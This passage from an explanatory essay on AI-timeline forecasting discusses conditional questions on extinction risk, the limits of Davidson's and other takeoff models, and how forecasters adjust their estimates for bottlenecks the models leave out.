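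The superforecasters then considered combinations of four high-scoring questions. If all four had the worrying answer, the superforecasters' average forecast of extinction risk would be about 11 times as high. Multiplying the average increases from the separate questions would have raised their original 0.25% forecast to over 350%. Warning signs overlap, just as bottlenecks do, so a forecaster can't judge them one at a time and then combine the results as if they were independent.

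In August 2024, Metaculus opened ten of the study's questions to the public (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). A more important test will be whether people change their forecasts as they said they would, which the researchers can check once the 2030 questions have answers. A question that changes beliefs may still not change any decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, which would show whether a decision-maker can do anything about a bottleneck.

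### Causes outside the model

These methods can rank only the bottlenecks that the model contains, and running more simulations would not reveal the ones it omits. Davidson's model has no input for data. It also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. Like the ranking in FLOP, it therefore gives no weight to the possibility that AGI requires a new idea.

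Using several models helps if they differ enough. Davidson's model and *GATE*, which gives 2034 with its median settings, both take the compute needed for AGI from the biological anchors approach. If that approach is wrong, both could be wrong in the same way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a very different method, which extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies. Revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This method needs no assumption about training requirements, but it includes no bottlenecks, so it can't be used to rank them. It also assumes that growth won't slow, even though growth eventually slowed in every earlier technology sector.

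The structure of a model can matter more than its data. When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model that December, the changes to the model moved its forecast more than new evidence did. Varying the inputs to the April model would not have shown the effect of these changes. Sarma and colleagues therefore want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with what happens.

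Forecasters can also adjust the result for factors the model leaves out, some of which could make progress faster. Lifland moved the December model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. The date by which Lifland was 90% confident it would arrive moved much further, from 2062 to 2085. Davidson made takeoff about 30% longer overall to allow for practical delays, but also added about 10 percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump.

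These adjustments are guesses, but publishing them separately lets readers see how much of the forecast comes from the model. In the office-work forecast, an 85% chance that there is no unlisted obstacle would lower the overall figure from 28% to about 24%. If the forecaster put that chance at 50%, the figure would be 14%. Ruling out an unlisted obstacle would then add 14 points, as much as solving continual learning. In that case, looking for missing bottlenecks could be more useful than refining the weights of those already on the list.
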